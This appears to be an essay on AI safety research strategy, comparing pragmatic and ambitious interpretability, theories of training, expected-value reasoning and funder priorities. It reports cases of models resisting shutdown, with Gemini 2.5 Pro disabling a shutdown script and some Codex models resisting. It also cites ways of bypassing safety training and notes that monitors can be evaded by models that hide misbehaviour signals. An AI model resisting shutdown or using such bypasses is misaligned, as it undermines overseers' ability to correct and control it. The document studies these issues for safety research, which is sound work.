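Nanda's team used to aim for a complete account of how networks compute. It changed direction partly because of its experience studying sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a network's activity with a given number of active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how to interpret a smaller, nonzero error. After six months, the team felt it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make a network's activity readable.

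The team learned more from proxy tasks, its name for measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a real safety goal. For example, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were still good at revealing unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal, but the team decided they did not justify the field's level of investment. It doubts it could have reached this conclusion confidently without proxy tasks.

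A project with a measurable task can fail early and visibly, which is a strong argument for research with a direct route to safety. Nanda's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. A theorist can also learn quickly whether a proof is correct, but may wait many years to learn whether the theorem matters for safety. For example, Lau and colleagues introduced their estimator of the local learning coefficient in 2023, but Ji and colleagues' comparison with an independently identified circuit in a billion-parameter model came three years later.

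Direct work can also give answers with little effort. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning rather than examining its internal activity. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This explanation may not apply to every model, since a follow-up by the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

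*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues that interpretability should be judged by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Some theory of training would do well by this standard. For instance, maximal update parametrisation helps developers choose step sizes, though that is not a safety decision.

Nanda's team would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked on an important task. But the team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not appear in the most capable ones. This is a serious problem for theories of training, since much of their evidence comes from small networks.

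### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The DeepMind team calls its new approach pragmatic, in contrast to the ambitious goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), given around the same time, again uses the Sonnet 4.5 case, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

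Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand a model's mechanism. First, it can help researchers distinguish between explanations that they can't tell apart from behaviour alone, for instance when the model might be scheming. Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works can better tell which changes would break it. Gao compares working without this understanding to fixing a program by toggling vaguely relevant settings until it runs again.

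Gao also thinks ambitious work has good feedback. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they train new models designed to be easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less impressive. Gao also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest tests of understanding.

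A commenter on Gao's post objects that nobody can fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter adds that even an answer to one narrow question might be wrong because of some structure that nobody checked, but still wants the field to include some ambitious work, since it may be more likely to apply to very different systems.

Ambitious interpretability has a definite goal and a theory of impact, even if both are remote, which distinguishes it from undirected research. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as a separate orientation from pragmatic interpretability and from developmental interpretability, which studies how models learn. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the crucial failures that behavioural methods miss. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*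 takes a position between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. It accepts the pragmatic view that progress depends on grounding research in actual behaviour and data, but argues that both approaches miss something.

A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that it is nearly impossible to state a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs, a point that applies more directly to undirected research. The commenter says that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and might never have invented them if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think incremental work can succeed should generally favour it.

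Neither argument settles the matter, because Newton and Darwin are hand-picked successes, and incremental progress usually depends on being able to learn from failures.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and that some fraction of the field should ideally pursue it. But it claims that too many interpretability researchers already do, because they find this work appealing. The disagreement is partly about how many people should do each kind of work. Nanda's team admits that it has trouble telling whether ambitious work is overcrowded.

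### How a detailed plan can go wrong

A specific theory of impact can still be wrong. If a plan needs four steps to succeed, and each has an independent 80% chance, the plan has only a 41% chance of working. Adding detail can make a plan more persuasive while making it less likely to work, because each added step can also fail.

Proxy tasks can also mislead, as Nanda's team acknowledges. A lie detector that detects only explicit plans to lie could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this problem affects the whole field. If researchers judge interpretability by how well it competes with simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives will meet that standard but may not produce understanding.

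Directed programmes can also share a weakness. A commenter on Gao's post observes that many pragmatic approaches look for a signal of misbehaviour and optimise against it. This favours models that misbehave without showing the signal, so the methods may stop working as people rely on them more. Task-directed interpretability, evaluation, and attempts to train away the behaviour that tests detect would all be vulnerable. If all three failed for the same reason, having three programmes would provide much less protection than it seemed to.

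*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the pragmatic work serves. It argues that ambitious interpretability could fundamentally change the prospects for alignment, for example by guaranteeing that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and that it is unclear how pragmatic interpretability could do so. The question is fair, but a guarantee that researchers never obtain would do little for safety.

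The Sonnet 4.5 result also gives only qualified support to directed research. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey's group usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and follows its curiosity until it understands what is happening. The group finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. But it was studying a frontier model with an obvious safety problem, so it was choosing from a much narrower range of questions than someone studying SGD for its own sake.

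### Is the theory of training intractable or crowded?

A commenter on Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda ranked the science of deep learning among the least impactful areas for people interested in alignment. The commenter preferred foundational work on agents, theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, studies of alignment failures in trained systems, and mechanistic interpretability. The reasons concerned tractability, neglectedness, and the risk of advancing capabilities, which was discussed earlier under premise 5.

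The commenter thought alignment researchers were unlikely to explain why machine learning works, because several academic fields had tried and none had settled the question. Hobbhahn agreed that the problem might be very hard and progress much slower than one would hope, but said that some important questions, such as which concepts a network learns and under what conditions, still require a better understanding of the entire training process.

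The argument from unresolved questions seems too strong. It would also count against some of the commenter's own alternatives, since nobody had solved the foundational problems of agency or found a general way to elicit latent knowledge. Since then, there has been more progress on local questions than on the general one.

The commenter argued that this research is not neglected, because everyone wants to understand machine learning, whether they care about alignment or capabilities. Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that SGD works so well that few people bother to understand the resulting models, which leaves many easy discoveries to be made. The commenter replied that this was a defence of interpretability, a narrower subject. The reader considered the two subjects closely connected, and was studying how biases in SGD affect whether individual neurons are easy to interpret.

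Both can be right, since the number of people working on a subject depends on how we define it. Many academics study generalisation, but according to *Quick Paper Review*, only three or four groups in independent AI safety still hope for a theory of deep learning. The same post describes widespread pessimism among academics, including some who used to work on theory. Neglect is much less encouraging for a newcomer when people have tried a subject and given up than when they have overlooked it.

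UK AISI lists several specific questions on which it knows of no prior work. One is whether theorists can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during repeated fine-tuning. Another is what developers would need to record during training to detect later whether a model had formed its own internal objective. An academic who only wants to explain generalisation has little reason to start with either question, so a safety researcher would probably add more by working on these than by joining the general search for a theory.

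### The reply to safety pragmatism

Biderman and colleagues respond to a related view they call safety pragmatism, which prioritizes reducing harm now by correcting models after training. They accept that this concern is legitimate and that short-term corrections are often necessary, but they argue that the corrections are brittle. Studies they cite show that people can undo or bypass safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmless data, asking a forbidden question in the past tense, or asking it in a language with little training data.

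Corrections can also leave the cause of a problem in place. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Biderman and colleagues attribute many recurring safety failures to this habit of fixing problems afterwards. They argue that a science of training would supplement existing safeguards and eventually prevent some failures.

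The evidence that corrections made after training are brittle is convincing. It is less clear that a better understanding of training would prevent the same failures. To show that it would, we would need to see a model whose training made it robust. The reply also supports studying training in general, including with a specific use in mind. For example, filtering dangerous texts from pretraining data is a direct intervention made before training.

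Curiosity about training might lead to such an intervention in the case of memorisation. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. A developer could use this to decide when to introduce sensitive data. But they also cite studies in which memorisation rises again near the end of training, and nobody yet has a theory that combines these effects. A developer who wants to prevent a model from memorising sensitive data would do better to leave it out of the training set.

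### How valuable would undirected research have to be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a directed project has a 30% chance of success and, if it succeeds, a 90% chance of doing so in time. If a timely success reduces risk by one unit, the project's expected value is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 units.

Suppose an undirected project has a 0.05 chance of producing an important result and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of producing it in time. The chance of a timely success is then 0.02, so that success would have to be worth 0.27 / 0.02 = 13.5 units to match the other project's expected value of 0.27 units. If the chance of being in time is only 0.1, the required value rises to 54 units.

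| Assumption | Value that undirected success must have |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 13.5 |
| Undirected result has a 0.1 chance of being in time | 54 |
| Undirected project has a 0.01 chance of success | 67.5 |
| Others would produce the undirected result in time anyway in half of cases | 27 |
| Directed method works on the real problem in only half of cases | 6.75 |

Each row after the first changes one of the original assumptions, and people in this debate dispute every one of those assumptions. The chance of being in time depends on forecasts of AI progress. The sceptic in the comments on Hobbhahn's agenda would lower the chance of success and raise the chance that academics would find the result anyway. Critics of proxy tasks would lower the value of directed work, because success on a proxy task may not carry over to a capable schemer.

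The most disputed input is probably the value of success. Someone who thinks many small improvements can make AI safe has little reason to value a theory at 54 times a successful directed project, but it might be worth far more to someone who thinks those improvements will all fail against superintelligent systems. A high enough value can justify any project, however unlikely it is to succeed, so it would help if supporters of a theory explained what it would prevent that cheaper methods would not.

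The calculation also leaves out harm from faster capabilities and benefits from partial results. It covers only one project, whereas a funder chooses a collection of projects. The first few directed projects may have a 0.3 chance of success, but the next might mostly repeat them.

Shared assumptions make this difference large. Suppose ten directed projects all rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 60% chance of success if it is. Each project then has a 30% chance of success overall. If one success is enough and we ignore timing, the probability that at least one succeeds is almost exactly 50%. An eleventh project that relies on the same assumption would raise this by about 0.003 percentage points, because if the assumption is true, at least one of the first ten will almost certainly succeed.

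An undirected project that had a 0.05 chance of success and did not rely on the assumption would raise the portfolio's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, or by 0.25 if only a tenth of such successes came in time. The funder should therefore choose the undirected project, even though any directed project would look six times as likely to succeed on its own. This is the best argument for funding some undirected research, but it holds only if the theory doesn't rely on what the other projects assume. It also doesn't follow that an individual researcher should switch to undirected work, since someone else in the portfolio may already be doing it.

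### What funders support

Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its 2025 call for proposals, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. It starred its eight favourites among the 21 research areas and put a dagger on three for which it would have a high bar. "Theoretical study of inductive biases" was one of the ten areas with neither mark.

The neighbouring entries suggest what would have raised or lowered the rating of inductive biases. Estimating rare misbehaviour is also a theoretical topic, but it received a star. It has a precise target, the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling, and researchers can check their methods in cases where sampling is still feasible. Designing more transparent architectures received a dagger because Open Philanthropy thought the topic's intellectual appeal had been "out of proportion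 to its tractability". Some people would say the same about theories of training, but Open Philanthropy did not attach that warning to inductive biases.

It also left some room for research without an obvious application. One suggested project was to explain why networks generalise so much better than most learning theory can guarantee. According to the guide, this question isn't directly related to the risks of powerful AI, but answering it will hopefully lead to better theories of how networks learn. Proposed research still couldn't rely heavily on unrealistic assumptions, and had to be feasibly applicable to systems like language models. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has also given a technical safety grant to Naomi Saphra, one of Biderman's co-authors.

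Open Philanthropy said in its call that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful. It thought such research might still be useful in time if dangerously superhuman systems take many years to arrive, if society slows AI development, or if AI assistants automate much of the research.

The British government's AI Security Institute leads another large programme, the Alignment Project, which has a research area for learning theory. Two of its questions come directly from singular learning theory: whether local learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty, and whether susceptibilities can show what change in the training data would produce a desired change in behaviour.

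UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants sharpen their theories of change (theories of impact) before choosing 60. Theorists could therefore get funding, but they had to explain how their work would help.

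One of the chosen projects is closely related to inductive bias. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser designed so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which SGD does not guarantee. If the new optimiser works on large models, it might be easier to predict which solution training will reach, and perhaps to steer training toward a complex aligned solution instead of a simpler misaligned one. The project began with a mathematical idea about optimisation, but it now has a stated safety use and a test at meaningful scale.

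UK AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.
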